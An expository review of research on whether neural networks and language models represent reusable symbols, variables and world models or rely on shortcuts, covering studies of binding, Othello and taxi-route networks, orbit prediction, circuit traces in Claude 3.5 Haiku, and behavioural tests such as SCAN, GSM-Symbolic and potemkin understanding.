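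Editing the vector at a word's own position was almost enough to replace that word with another. Moving a word to a new role usually required editing vectors at later positions too. The model seems to store a word's identity mostly at one position and its role across several.

Because word order had fitted the full stops so well, these edits might only have been changing a word's place in the sequence. The researchers tested this with pairs of edits that change word order in the same way but grammar in different ways. In "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian", moving "popular" from fifth to eighth place makes it describe the object, the librarian. In "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", the same move makes it describe the librarian in the phrase after the object, instead of the object itself, the tutor.

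An edit designed for one sentence should also work on the other if only word order matters. In sentences with prepositional phrases like these, the edit designed for the sentence worked 94 to 100% of the time, and the edit designed for the other worked at most 7% of the time. The difference was less clear with relative clauses, where the mismatched edit worked up to 61% of the time. The model evidently uses grammatical roles, though in some sentences they overlap with word order.

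These edits are the best available answer to Fodor and McLaughlin. No single number in the vector stands for "polite", since the edit changes all of them slightly. But the encoded part predictably changes what the model does, and the effect depends on the part's role.

### Pairings the formula had never seen

The formula could fit well even if the network had a separate, unrelated vector for every pairing of element and role. McCoy and colleagues therefore left some pairings out of the data they used to fit the formula. For example, that data might include C in other places and other letters in third place, but never C in third place. The network's own training data included the omitted pairings.

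If the network builds "C in third place" from reusable parts, the formula can predict the vector for that pairing. If the network stores the pairing as a unit, the formula can do no better than chance. With three hidden pairings in one list, chance would put all three letters in the right places one time in six. The researchers checked this reasoning on two networks built for the test. The formula predicted the hidden pairings when the network used tensor products, and failed completely when the network had a random vector for each pairing. It fit both networks well on the pairings that weren't hidden, so a good fit there couldn't show which kind of network it was.

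The formula did much better than guessing for almost all the trained networks, including GPT-OSS on every task except arithmetic. On the examples the researchers used to tune the method, each with two hidden pairings, it was right 43% of the time for GPT-OSS on arithmetic, where guessing would give 50%, and 94 to 100% of the time on the other five tasks. The formula may have failed on arithmetic because GPT-OSS stores some pairings of numbers and positions as single units, or because the researchers chose the wrong roles.

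The results for full stops depended on a penalty that discouraged the formula from using more dimensions than it needed. The penalty raised the formula's accuracy on hidden pairings in three language models from zero to between 86 and 90%. Using it is reasonable because a formula with too many dimensions can memorise each pairing separately. The penalty couldn't have produced correct predictions if the models' vectors had no reusable parts.

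This test examines how a network stores pairings it has already seen, but a network could store those systematically and still fail on new ones. In an earlier study, networks trained on sentences where "hedgehog" appeared only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the word-vector arithmetic that turns "king" into "queen". Training shapes the vector for "queen" to fit this pattern. If "queen" had never appeared in the training text, its vector would have stayed arbitrary and the arithmetic would have failed.

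### Three kinds of attention head

Yang and colleagues studied the steps of a computation, which the formula leaves out. They gave Llama3-70B two complete examples of a pattern, either A B A or A B B, and an incomplete third, all made from randomly chosen words. The model completed the third correctly 95% of the time. Because the words were random, it couldn't have relied on which words usually go together.

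An attention layer has many heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. In this model, a different kind of head carries out each of the three stages that the researchers found. Symbol abstraction heads turn words into variables by comparing the words within an example. Symbolic induction heads then predict the next variable from the completed examples, and retrieval heads find the word that matches that variable.

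To show that the first two kinds carry variables and not words, the researchers copied the heads' outputs from one text to another. Here is a shortened version of the test, with one complete example in each text:

| Text | Pattern | Next word |
|---|---|---|
| dog cup dog, pen sky | A B A | pen |
| cup dog dog, sky pen | A B B | pen |

The correct next word is "pen" in both texts, but it is the first word of its group in the upper text and the second in the lower one. Suppose a head's output in the upper text is replaced with its output from the lower one. If the head carries the word "pen", the answer shouldn't change. If it carries the variable B, the model should choose the second word of the upper text's last group, "sky". Copying these heads' outputs did make the model more likely to choose "sky", which is wrong for both original texts. A similar test, which swapped the words but kept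 the pattern the same, showed that retrieval heads carry the word itself.

The researchers also removed heads to find out whether the model needed them. Removing the heads with the largest effects quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero. Removing the heads with the smallest effects from the same layers did as much damage only when nearly all of them were gone. The symbolic induction heads were also mostly different from ordinary induction heads, which find an earlier copy of a word and repeat what came after it.

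This is good evidence that the model uses something like variables on a task that Marcus and others have long used to argue for symbols. But the task is very simple, and the copying and removal tests used only 20 prompts each. The variables also weren't perfectly abstract, since the outputs of the first two kinds of head still contained some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest this could be why language models, like people, reason differently about different subject matter even when the logical form is the same.

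### Losing track in the middle of a list

Models also have to bind facts they read in a prompt, such as who loves which food. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models attach matching vectors, which work like tags, to a thing and its attribute. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) linked binding to directions that record the order in which things appear. Both findings fit the idea that a model, given one member of a pair, finds the pair and then reads off the other member.

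Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that order works only for short lists or near the ends of long ones. They compared three methods that a model might use, with texts like these:

| | Original text | Other text |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| Second pair | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| Third pair | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| Fourth pair | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
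| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

They ran a model on the other text, copied the vector at the text's final position, and put it into the same place while the model processed the original text. If the vector encodes "look in the second pair", the model should answer "jam". If it encodes "find what goes with Ann", the answer should be "ale". If it points directly to "pie", the answer should be "pie". The model's normal answer to the original question is "tea", so each possibility gives a different word.

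Nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights used all three methods. In the small model Gemma-2-2b, with 20 groups of items in the list, position determined the answer at the start and end but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Most answers that fitted none of the three methods were items close to the position that the copied vector indicated. A formula combining the three methods matched the model's probabilities with a score of 0.95 out of 1. A formula using position alone scored 0.44, worse than treating every item as equally likely.

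A model needs the direct pointer because attention can't use later words. When the model processes "Tim" in "Tim loves tea", it hasn't reached "tea" yet, so it can't store "tea" at the position for "Tim". To answer "Who loves tea?", it needs another way to find "Tim".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then put irrelevant sentences between the pairs. With about 10,000 tokens of this text, information about position almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first pair, and the method of searching for the name in the question also became weaker. They suggest this could explain why language models often miss facts in the middle of a long text. The experiments used open models that are now well behind the best ones, which may handle much longer lists.

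### Exact and approximate symbols

Fodor and Pylyshyn would expect a network that succeeds at these tasks to implement a symbol system. The findings give them considerable support, since training produced reusable elements, roles, and something like variables in networks that began with random weights. Yang and colleagues say their results can be read as vindicating the claim that thought needs some form of symbol processing. The results also count against the claim that a network must have the machinery for symbol processing from the start.

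But neither group concludes that the networks implement symbol systems exactly. Yang and colleagues think Llama3-70B probably carries out an approximate version of their three steps. McCoy and colleagues defend what Smolensky called limitivism, the view that networks get closer to being symbol systems as some quantity, such as the amount of training, increases, but never quite become them. They leave open which quantity.

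One of their reasons is that about a tenth of their edits failed. This is weak evidence on its own, because an edit could also fail if the network had exact symbols but the researchers had described its roles slightly wrongly. The traces of particular words in Llama3-70B's variables and the mistakes in long lists are better evidence. A Prolog interpreter looking up the tenth fact in a list would not tend to return the ninth or eleventh, and it would treat A B A the same way whatever A and B were.

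The approximate view fits the present evidence better than the view that the symbols are exact and the memory that holds them is noisy. Noisy memory would explain the mistakes in long lists better than it would explain the traces of words, because those traces appeared in a task with only a few words to remember. On the approximate view, these networks meet the recombination condition on many structured tasks, but their reliability depends on the length of the text and sometimes on the words in it.

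## Do networks reason from a model of the subject or from shortcuts?

A network with reusable concepts might reason from a world model, which is an internal representation of a domain's states and the rules by which they change. In a board game, for example, it would represent where every piece stands and apply general rules to that position. Or the network might rely on shortcuts, which are learned regularities that give right answers on familiar inputs without representing the underlying rule. A pupil who adds whenever a problem contains the word "altogether" is using a shortcut.

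Much of the evidence comes from small networks trained on games, maps or orbits. Researchers know the correct states and rules in these domains, so they can compare them with what the network has learned.

### An Othello board learned from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. If Black has a disc on C4 and White has discs on D4 and E4, Black can play F4 and turn both white discs black.

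Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, with no mention of colours or which squares are neighbours, and the network had to predict the next square. On new games, its top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memory of particular games can't explain this, because another network was trained without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate across games with all four openings was still only 0.02%.

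Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from the activation vectors whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares. Probes with a hidden layer misclassified only 1.7% at the network's best layer, compared with 26% in a network with random weights.

The researchers tested whether the network used this board by changing the network's vectors until the probe's output showed one disc in a different colour. They repeated the change in each later layer, because those layers would otherwise have restored information about the original board. The network's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board.

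Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, explained why the linear probes had failed. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, so its categories are "mine", "yours" and "empty". If one direction has the value 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", the value for a black disc changes sign every turn even when the disc isn't flipped, so no linear probe for "black" can track it through the game. Linear probes for "mine" and "yours" worked well, and simple vector arithmetic along these directions controlled the predicted moves. This coding is also simpler, because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players.

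*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that seven language models trained on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, all learned the layout of the board, so the result doesn't depend on one design.

### Rules that cover only a few squares

The network's accurate representation of the board does not show how the network updates it. In 2024 Jennifer Lin and colleagues examined individual neurons in the Othello network and concluded that it had learned a "bag of heuristics". *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) quotes a typical heuristic: if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs".

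The network's rule covers one corner of one row, whereas a programmer would write one rule for trapping discs and apply it to every square and direction. The network's rule also ignores the colours of the discs on B4 and C4, so it would sometimes be wrong without other rules to correct it. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), Singh and colleagues described each neuron by a set of conditions on the board and found that the neurons for trapping discs were concentrated in two of the later layers.

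These findings are consistent with the earlier ones. The network represents the states of the game well, but it uses many local rules in place of the few general ones. Its mistakes fit this explanation. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) report in *From States to Dynamics* that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves rises during a game and reaches 7.1% by move 58. Li and colleagues' figure of 0.01% is much lower because it counts only how often the network's top choice is illegal. A program with the rules of Othello would give illegal moves no probability at any stage.

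### A taxi network and an impossible street map

Legal moves are weak evidence of a world model when most moves are legal anyway. Vafa, Chen and colleagues illustrate this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) with a version of Connect Four that has 1,000 rows and continues until the board is full. A program that picks one of the seven columns at random, without keeping any record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

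They proposed two stricter tests, based on a theorem about systems with a finite number of states. The compression test takes two different histories that lead to the same state and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes histories that lead to different states and checks whether the network recognises continuations that are possible after one but not the other. Such a continuation may be many moves long, so checking only the next move can miss a network's failure to tell the states apart.

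Vafa and colleagues tried these tests on transformers trained to give directions in Manhattan. Their map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave an origin and a destination, followed by directions such as "N" or "SW". One network learned from shortest routes, a second from routes that were shortest after small random changes to the street lengths, and a third from random walks. All three networks' top choice for the next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-route network were the shortest possible.

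The stricter tests gave worse results. The shortest-route network scored 0.10 out of 1 on compression, and the random-walk network scored 0.50, though it was nearly perfect on distinction. Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map implied by the random-walk network's routes. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and streets that would have had to pass above others. Occasional errors alone wouldn't produce such a map. When the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real Manhattan.

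The shortest-route network also handled detours poorly. When the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, its share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. With 10% replaced, the share fell to 8%.

### An accurate map that the network misreads

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside these networks and found that the random-walk network has an accurate map after all. They averaged the activation vectors for each intersection to get a direction for it. They edited the network's representation of the taxi's position by subtracting the direction for its current intersection and adding the one for an intersection next to the destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the network output the turn that led from the new intersection to the destination. When they used directions for random intersections instead, it did so in 8%. This is the kind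 of evidence Williams asks for, because the match between the vectors and the streets helps explain the network's success.

The impossible streets came mainly from the network's errors about the taxi's location. The network packs thousands of intersections into a small part of its vector space, so their directions overlap. When a taxi has made many turns and is still far from its destination, the signal for its position weakens, and the signal for another intersection can become stronger than it. The network may then choose a turn that is legal at that other intersection but not at the taxi's. Positions at least 60 moves into a route and 20 from the destination made up 0.1% of the network's usual data but 5.4% of the data in the test that produced the strange map.

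Strengthening the correct position after every turn raised the share of routes without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. So the weak signal explains much of the failure, but not all of it. The compression test also measures more than whether the network's vectors encode the correct intersection. In 94 pairs of routes that failed the test, Beckmann and colleagues could read the correct intersection from the vectors after both routes.

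The networks trained on shortest routes did much worse on nearly every measure. In this table, the first two rows come from Vafa and colleagues and the others from Beckmann and colleagues:

| Measure | Shortest routes | Shortest routes, altered lengths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression score (1 is perfect) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Valid routes with 10% random detours | 8% | 3% | 100% |
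| Intersections identified with at least 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where editing the position usually worked | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
| Streets read correctly from the vectors | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |

The result in the third row depends partly on the method, because a linear probe that Vafa and colleagues trained on the shortest-route network identified the current intersection 91% of the time. But the results from the edits and the detours both support the original conclusion, so it still looks right for the two networks trained on shortest routes.

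The training data probably explain the contrast. A network trained only on efficient routes rarely has to learn about streets that lead away from the destination. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello, where a network trained on random games kept playing legally after they replaced some of its moves, while one trained on championship games failed immediately.

### Orbits without Newton's law

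In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which made their positions predictable. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by gravity, a force that also explains falling objects and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits also learns the force that explains them.

They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect. They then tested how it generalised from a few examples of something new, an approach they call an inductive bias probe. If the network represents masses, distances and velocities, it should easily learn another quantity that depends on them. The force between a planet and its sun is such a quantity:

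F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

The researchers trained the network further on 1% of the forces in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They also trained it on forces from thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which leaves out the distance. When a simple method received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time, so the examples were enough for a system that already had the right variables.

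Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on Othello. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained networks on 100 examples. A network that generalises by board should give the same answer for two move sequences that lead to the same position. Their Othello-trained transformer scored 0.70, no better than one without Othello training. It also tended to give the same answer for different boards if they allowed the same legal moves.

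They got a more favourable result when they trained networks to answer a new question about the board, whether black or white had more discs. A transformer already trained on Othello reached 96% accuracy, while one that started from random weights reached 75%. This would be surprising if the first network had learned nothing about the board beyond which moves are legal. The taxi network, which has an accurate map, also gives similar vectors to intersections with the same legal turns. A network can therefore group states by their legal moves and still represent the states themselves.

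*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the orbit network's failure to its input. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own random starting vector, so the network had to learn which positions were close together. It learned this only roughly, and a network can't calculate a force from distances it doesn't represent accurately.

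Liu and colleagues gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, with some noise added during training. A network given 100 past positions represented the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. A network given only two positions did the reverse. Two positions are enough in principle, because they show where the planet is and how fast it is moving, and Newton's law determines the rest of its path. The network given 100 positions made better predictions.

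A network that fits ellipses has a model of orbits, since Kepler's law holds for every orbit in the data. This model is narrower than Newton's, which would also cover a passing star. However, the probes show only that the networks contain these quantities. Liu and colleagues also simplified the original task by using a single time interval between positions.

### From Dallas to Austin by way of Texas

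Language models learn from text on so many subjects that nobody can write down all the states and rules they ought to represent. Researchers can still trace how a model reaches a particular answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced the model's feed-forward networks with sparse features, much like those of a sparse autoencoder, and mapped which features made which others more active. They then checked the main steps by changing the features in the original model.

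One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answered "Austin", and the trace showed these steps:

1. The word "Dallas" activated features for Texas.
2. The word "capital" activated features that promote naming a capital.
3. Together, these activated features that promote the word "Austin".

The model answered "Sacramento" when the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, and "Victoria" when they used features for British Columbia. The later steps therefore used whatever region the features represented, much as the grandparent rule uses whichever person fills the variable Y.

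The trace also contained a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypassed Texas. The two words often appear together, so this connection could help the model answer without using the fact that Dallas is in Texas. The model used a reasoning step and a shortcut at the same time to support the same answer. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so clear traces like this one may not be typical.

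### Two ways to add 36 and 59

A conventional program can add numbers in the way children learn at school:

```
carry = 0
for each column, starting from the right:
    s = top digit + bottom digit + carry
    write the last digit of s
    carry = 1 if s is more than 9, otherwise 0
if carry is 1: write 1
```

For 36 + 59, the right-hand column gives 6 + 9 = 15, so the program writes 5 and carries 1. The next column gives 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, and the answer is 95.

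Lindsey and colleagues found a different method in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One group of features estimated that the answer was near 92. Another group responded to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and indicated that the answer ended in 5. Later features combined the two to give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

The rough estimate replaces the carried digit. A method like this gives the right answer whenever the estimate is within 5 of the true sum, but a worse estimate would make the answer wrong by a multiple of 10. The program doesn't rely on an estimate and works unchanged on numbers with 50 digits. For longer numbers, the approximate size and the last digit wouldn't be enough to determine the sum, so the model would also need features for the digits in between.

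When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It had learned from text how people explain addition, while its own method developed separately during training. The program gives no explanation of its method, but anyone who reads its code can see what it does.

Kumar and colleagues cite this trace as evidence that the model uses heuristics instead of a unified algorithm. They also cite Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, who found in 2024 that language models did arithmetic with many rules that each applied only in certain cases, such as within a range of numbers. Calling the method heuristic is fair, but part of Claude's method is quite general. The features for 6 plus 9 also became active in texts that never mentioned addition, including a table of astronomical measurements where predicting the next number required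 such a sum. Someone who adds by carrying also has to memorise that 6 + 9 is 15.

### Equal outputs and disorderly insides

Kumar and colleagues suspect that standard training often produces what they call fractured, entangled representations. A representation is fractured if the network stores one concept as several unconnected pieces and uses different pieces in different contexts. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect one another, for example if changing a person's hair colour in a picture also changes the trees behind them.

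Kumar and colleagues' main evidence is a picture of a skull from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by choosing their favourites from a set of 15 and letting software produce variations. Each image was the output of a small network that took a pixel's horizontal and vertical position and its distance from the centre, and gave the pixel's colour. The researchers took a new network with the same architecture and random starting weights, and used standard training to make it reproduce the skull, with a result that looks identical to the original.

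Each input is a point in the picture, so the researchers could draw each neuron's activity as an image. The bred network becomes symmetrical in its early layers and stays symmetrical, with separate neurons for features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons' activity forms an irregular patchwork, and the two sides match only in the final output.

Two networks can differ in this way and still produce the same outputs. If a network first converts a pixel's horizontal position x into |x|, its distance from the middle line, then everything it computes from |x| is the same on both sides. Another network could learn one formula for the left side and an unrelated formula for the right that happens to give the same colours. Testing the outputs would not distinguish the two networks, even if the test covered every pixel.

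The difference appeared when the researchers varied single weights. In the bred network, changing some weights opened the skull's mouth or made it wink. In the trained network, the changes produced meaningless distortions. The trained network might have contained the same order along different axes, as Geiger and colleagues found in their network for comparing pairs, so Kumar and colleagues also tested other axes and random directions of change. They still found disorder.

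The experiment shows that perfect performance doesn't guarantee an orderly representation, but it is weak evidence about how common the problem is in large models. The network was trained to produce only one picture, so its training didn't reward the ability to draw another skull. A language model has to use the same facts in many texts, which may push it towards shared representations. Kumar and colleagues raise this possibility when they ask what would happen if a network learned trillions of skulls. They also don't claim that standard training always causes fracture.

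Kumar and colleagues' evidence about large models comes mostly from behaviour. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers, but gave the wrong total for the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese in all three attempts. GPT-4 got such questions right. They acknowledge that nobody knows whether GPT-4 had unified its ways of adding or had just learned enough separate ones. GPT-3's mistakes are ambiguous too, since it might have used a single method for adding but extracted the wrong numbers from the sentence.

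### Evidence from larger models

Changing a model's internal parts gives more direct evidence of fracture. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) measures how much disabling a fact in one task, such as a multiple-choice question, affects the same fact in another. In OLMo-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, many of the scores for countries' official languages were below 0.2, on a measure capped at 1. This suggests that the model partly stores the same fact separately for different tasks, which fits what Johnston and colleagues inferred about facts in two-step questions.

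Tests of behaviour have also found inconsistencies in larger models. Vafa and colleagues (2024) gave language models puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer but scored only 0.21 on the compression test, meaning that it often judged a further statement differently after two sets of clues that allowed the same arrangements. Given the taxi results, a low compression score doesn't prove that the model represented the two situations differently.

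Their 2025 study included three models trained to reason at length before answering: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, the models received 450 positions of a planet and ten values of the force, without being told that the values were forces. The masses don't change within a system, so a model could have predicted the remaining values by noticing that they fall with the square of the distance. Most of the predictions were poor, and none of the formulas fitted to them was Newton's law. The models could certainly have stated the law if asked, but they evidently either didn't recognise that it applied or failed to apply it accurately to hundreds of numbers.

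This was a small experiment on models that are now well behind the best ones. Vafa and colleagues couldn't run their full test, which requires retraining a model many times, because the companies don't release the weights and retraining would have been expensive. How much a model relies on a world model rather than shortcuts is therefore hardest to determine for the strongest models.

### Why the difference is a matter of degree

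There is no sharp line between a shortcut and a general rule, because a rule can cover a single square, a range of numbers or every possible case. A network can also combine the two, as Claude did in the Dallas example. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025), Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define a world model with exact equations but accept a good approximation in practice. On their view, a network that roughly satisfies the definition has a world model that explains part of its behaviour, and heuristics may explain the rest.

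Symbolic programs also vary in whether they reason from a model of the subject or from shortcuts. MYCIN used a shortcut when it checked that a patient was over 17 before considering alcoholism, though a person wrote the check as an explicit rule. A programmer could also write an Othello program as thousands of special cases. Kumar and colleagues compare fractured representations to badly written software in which programmers have copied the same procedure into many files with small differences.

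No single score can place a network on this scale, because the tests measure different things. Probes and edits show whether the network represents the current state and uses it. Examining neurons shows how many cases each of its rules covers. Testing it on detours and rare situations shows how reliably its parts work together, and training it on new questions shows whether it can use its knowledge for other tasks. The random-walk taxi network does very well on states and less well on reliability. The Othello network also does well on states, but many of its rules cover few cases.

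Behavioural tests can reveal a failure without identifying its cause, as happened with the impossible street map. Examining the network's internals can identify the cause, but only if researchers look for the right variables. The first Othello probes looked for black and white pieces rather than the current player's and the opponent's.

Having a world model of one subject also doesn't mean a network can build others. The AI researcher Andrew Ng cited the Othello work as support for the view that language models build world models and to some extent understand the world. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts Ng's view if "understanding" means using a learned representation within its own domain. But the Othello experiments didn't test whether the trained network could work out the rules of another game from examples.

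## Which tests of behaviour separate concepts from word patterns?

Most companies don't release the weights of their strongest models, so outside researchers have to judge those models mainly by their behaviour. A right answer is weak evidence of a concept, because a model could produce it from memory or from a pattern in the wording. The evidence is stronger when memory or the pattern would have led to a wrong answer. Researchers have therefore designed tests to rule out particular alternative explanations, and a test that rules out one may not rule out another.

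### New combinations of familiar words

A system that stores whole phrases will fail on a new phrase even if it knows every word in it. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni designed the SCAN dataset in 2018 to detect this failure. It pairs 20,910 short commands with the actions that carry them out, so "walk twice" goes with WALK WALK and "run after walk" with WALK RUN. They trained recurrent networks, the usual design for language before transformers, on a random 80% of the commands. The best networks got more than 99% of the remaining commands right.

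Lake and Baroni then held back all the longer "jump" commands, so the networks trained on "jump" only by itself, along with the longer commands for other actions. A child who can follow "walk twice" and learns "jump" can follow "jump twice", but the networks got only about 1% of the longer "jump" commands right. They had done well on the random 80% split because their training data included commands very similar to each test command. Fodor and Pylyshyn had expected this kind of failure thirty years earlier.

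In 2023, Lake and Baroni reported a network that passed this kind of test. They trained it by meta-learning, giving it a different invented language in each round. They also taught 25 people an invented language, in which "dax" might mean a red circle and "fep" might mean doing something three times, so "dax fep" would mean three red circles. After 14 examples, people interpreted new phrases correctly about 81% of the time, and the network about 82%. The network also made some of the same mistakes as people, such as giving one circle for each word, though the researchers had encouraged this by including such mistakes in its training. It handled nearly all the "jump" commands in SCAN, but still failed when an answer had to be longer than any in its training.

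A system cannot pass a test like SCAN by memorizing whole phrases. The 2023 result shows that a network without built-in symbols can pass with the right training. SCAN's original commands are now a poor test of language models, which may have read them online. Pashby's more recent family puzzles test a similar ability using made-up relation words, and models did well on them when they could write out their working.

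### The same problem with different numbers

GSM8K, a collection of more than 8,000 school mathematics problems, has been public since 2021, so a high score might come from memory. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of the problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times and tested 25 models on the results. They also made harder versions with extra conditions, and versions with an extra clause that makes no difference to the answer. These are the percentages of right answers for four of the models:

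| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two conditions added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

The two stronger models lost little when only the names and numbers changed, so they can't have been relying on memorised answers. Even the smaller models' losses are uncertain, because Mirzadeh and colleagues treated each model's score on the original 100 problems as exact. A model that would get 85% of all such problems right could easily score 81 or 89 on a particular hundred. Desi Ivanova and colleagues used a statistical test that allows for this and found no significant difference. Mirzadeh and colleagues disagree with the test's assumptions but accept that the result follows from them.

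The irrelevant clauses had a much larger effect. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. A system that had learned to turn every number in a problem into a step of the calculation would make this mistake.

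Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and can't reason logically. This explanation fits the weaker models better than o1-preview, which did as well on the longer problems as on the shorter ones. Some of the extra clauses are also confusing. One problem gives the cost of ten loaves and ten muffins, then asks how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". People normally assume a condition is there for a reason, and the researchers didn't test how many schoolchildren would ignore this one. The models are now two years old, and o1-preview, which was trained to reason at length, had the smallest drop of the four.

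### Familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules

Changing the numbers in a problem doesn't change the method needed to solve it, so a model could pass such a test with a method that works only in the usual setting. In 2023 Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues tested for this by changing the rules of familiar tasks. One task was addition in base 9, where the number after 8 is written 10. In ordinary arithmetic, 36 + 48 = 84. In base 9, the right-hand column adds to fourteen, which is one nine and five left over, so the answer is 85. Someone who understands carrying needs only to carry at nine instead of ten.

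GPT-4 added two-digit numbers almost perfectly in base 10 and much less well in base 9. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in the rarely used bases 9 and 11. The researchers also asked easier questions, such as which number comes next in the unusual base, to check that the models had understood the instructions. The results suggest that GPT-4 relied partly on patterns learned from common kinds of arithmetic. Claude 3.5 Haiku's features for particular pairs of final digits would likewise indicate the wrong digit in another base.

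If a model passes a test that changes the usual rules, such as adding in base 9 instead of base 10, it can't be using a method that works only under the usual rules. Failing doesn't show that the model has no concept of addition, since most adults would also be slower and less accurate in base 9, especially without paper. A developer can also easily spoil the test by training a model on base 9 problems, which can be generated in any quantity. Testers can avoid this only by inventing rules that no model has been trained on.

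### Defining a concept and applying it

A person who can define a haiku can usually recognise one, so teachers accept a good definition as evidence of understanding. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether a good definition is also evidence of understanding in language models. They call a set of questions a keystone if no person who misunderstands the concept could answer all of them correctly. People misunderstand haiku in a few predictable ways, such as thinking the middle line has eight syllables, and asking for a definition exposes these mistakes. But a model might misunderstand haiku in a way that no person does, and still define the form perfectly. They call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages in the story about Potemkin.

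They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and calculated a potemkin rate as follows:

1. The model defines a concept. The researchers continue only if the definition is right.
2. They give the model tasks that use the concept, and work out the share it gets wrong.
3. If guessing would be right half the time, they double this share, so that guessing gives a rate of 1.

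The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Their overall potemkin rate was 0.55 for judging whether something was an example of the concept, and 0.40 both for producing an example and for editing one. The rate for judging examples is double the error rate, so the models got 27.5% of those yes-or-no questions wrong, which is poor but much better than guessing. In one case, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to follow it in a poem, and then recognised that its own words didn't rhyme.

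Another test measured how often models contradicted themselves about whether their own examples were correct. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and o3-mini scored 0.03, so this inconsistency isn't a fixed property of language models. In a third test, models wrote new questions, answered them and then graded the answers. Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, correctly answered that they were third cousins, and then did not accept that answer when grading it.

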